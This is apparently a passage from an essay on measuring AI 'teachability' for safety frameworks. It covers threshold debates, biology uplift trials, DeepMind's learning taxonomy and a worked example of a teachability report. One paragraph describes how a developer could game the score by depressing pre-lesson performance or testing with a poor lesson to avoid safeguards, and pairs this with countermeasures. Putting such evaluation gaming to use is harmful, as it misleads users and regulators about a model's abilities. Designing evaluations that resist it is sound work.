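Models have since become much better at learning within a task, as their progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 shows. This progress addresses only part of Patel's argument, because a model that works out a game in its context has not learned it permanently. Saved notes and skill documents help, but someone has to check that they are correct, and the harness has to retrieve them when they are needed. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much a model improves over weeks of work as well as within one conversation.

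### Arguments against a threshold for teachability

The most persuasive objection to tracking teachability separately is that teachability amplifies other abilities, so a developer can look for the danger directly by testing each dangerous skill with the best instructions it can find. After those tests, a general teachability score adds only an estimate of what better instructions might do.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested that developers judge when a model needs stronger safeguards partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Like teachability, perplexity reflects a general ability rather than a hazard, so being general may not rule teachability out. But perplexity is much easier to standardise, since measuring it requires a fixed set of texts and no teacher.

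A teachability score depends on the task, the harness and, as Cupiał and colleagues found, the teacher. In SkillsBench, the same documents raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 18.2 points in one harness and 11.1 in another. If a developer set a threshold of 15 points, the model would exceed it only in the first harness.

Progress can also make a model look less teachable, because a strong model has little room left to gain. An old model could therefore meet a threshold based on raw gain while a new one that scores higher both before and after the lesson does not. Normalised gain can also hide the new model's advantage by giving both models the same score. Testers can leave more room for improvement by inventing harder material, but they have to keep doing so as models improve.

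Developers may also manipulate the measure. A company that wanted to advertise a teachable model could train it to do worse before the lesson. If this lowered the initial score from 50% to 30% and left the final score at 70%, the raw gain would double from 20 points to 40 and the normalised gain would rise from 0.4 to 0.57, with no benefit to users. If a high teachability score instead required expensive safeguards, the company would have an incentive to test the model with a poor lesson. Publishing both scores would reveal a lowered starting point, and letting an outside tester choose the lesson would make a deliberately poor one less likely.

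These arguments are stronger against setting a threshold for teachability than against measuring it. A developer could avoid most of the difficulties by adding one rule to the categories it already tracks. It would treat a model as having reached a dangerous level if the model reaches that level after a lesson that a likely user could find or write. The developer would still have to decide which lessons count, but would not need a separate threshold for learning.

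A developer can leave an ability out of its safety framework and still address it in other ways. In 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

### Uplift studies measure the human side

Developers already track how much models help people. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry depends on whether a model gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. Google similarly asks how much a model adds to what people with low to medium resources could do without generative AI. Researchers call this added ability "uplift".

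In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

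This result is reassuring about those models, but it does not establish that they gave no help. If a model raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, a trial of this size with two equal groups would miss the effect about half the time. The models are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

In an uplift study, people can consult the model while they work, so they may succeed by following its advice without learning anything they could use later. To find out whether they learned, researchers would have to take the model away and give them new tasks. Whether people learn matters less for safety, since someone with bad intentions could keep using the model.

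Uplift also reflects some of the model's own teachability. A model that uses a person's description of what went wrong well can give better advice for the next attempt, which will improve that person's results. Researchers can therefore estimate the combined effect without separately scoring how well the model learns.

### Learning in Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Developers can measure learning without attaching consequences to it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a framework for comparing AI systems with people on ten broad abilities, including memory, reasoning and learning. They define learning as gaining knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, and list six kinds:

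- forming concepts from examples
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- acquiring a skill through practice
- learning a language, including programming languages

Demonstrations and simple feedback fit the list easily. The definition includes instruction, but the list has no separate entry for learning from an explanation or a page of rules. This is a significant gap for tracking teachability, because much of what people and models gain from short lessons comes from explanations and rules.

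Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and models the same instructions, examples and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and each AI system's score would be the percentage of them it outperforms. This is a much better human baseline than one linguistics student or seven players of a text adventure. But a percentile on a single test still reflects both what the test-taker learned and what they already knew, so testers would also need a pretest.

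The researchers acknowledge that good tests of learning are scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google DeepMind had launched a public competition to build tests for the framework. The researchers recommend private questions, outside verification, and testing the whole system, including its harness. They accept that, as a result, a model can seem more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

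### What a usable report would contain

A developer could publish a short teachability report with each major model. Suppose it writes 200 problems that depend on an invented set of rules, and a one-page lesson that explains the rules. It tests the model in a fresh conversation for each condition and gets these results:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No lesson | 30% |
| Irrelevant lesson of the same length | 33% |
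| Correct lesson | 58% |
| False lesson | 12% |
| A week later, without notes | 30% |
| A week later, with the model's saved notes | 50% |

The raw gain is 28 points, but the irrelevant lesson also raised the score by 3, perhaps because it showed the model how to write its answers. That leaves 25 points for the content of the lesson (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 34). The normalised gain, measured from the score with the irrelevant lesson, is 25 / 67 = 0.37. If the lesson includes feedback, the report also needs the score from retrying without feedback, since extra attempts alone can produce about half the gain.

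The fall to 12% after the false lesson suggests that the model uses what it reads, but the report should also give the share of answers that follow the false rule. If 46% of answers follow that rule after the false lesson and only 5% match it without any lesson, the model is clearly applying what it was told. The developer should then test whether the model accepts false lessons from people with no authority to instruct it, because a model can learn easily without being selective about whose corrections it accepts. The other checks for whether a lesson added a skill would help interpret the result.

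The delayed test in this example comes after a week of unrelated work. Without notes, the model scores 30% again, as expected if its weights have not changed. With notes, it keeps 20 of the 28 points it gained. It may have lost the other 8 because the notes were poor or because the harness failed to retrieve them, so the developer should also test the model with the notes placed directly in its prompt.

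Each of these scores should come with a description of the model version, the harness and the person or model that wrote the lesson. The report should also include the developer's tests of dangerous abilities, with and without instruction, though it may have to withhold the lessons. If people take the same test, they should get the same materials and enough time to read them.

Finally, the report should give the cost of teaching, along with the lesson's length, the time spent writing it and the extra computing it requires. Suppose a specialist paid $80 an hour spends three hours writing a lesson that raises the success rate by 25 percentage points. Over 1,000 tasks, the lesson produces 250 more successes, at about $1 each before computing costs. Over ten tasks, it produces two or three more, at nearly $100 each, so a company with so few tasks might do better to pay the specialist to do them.
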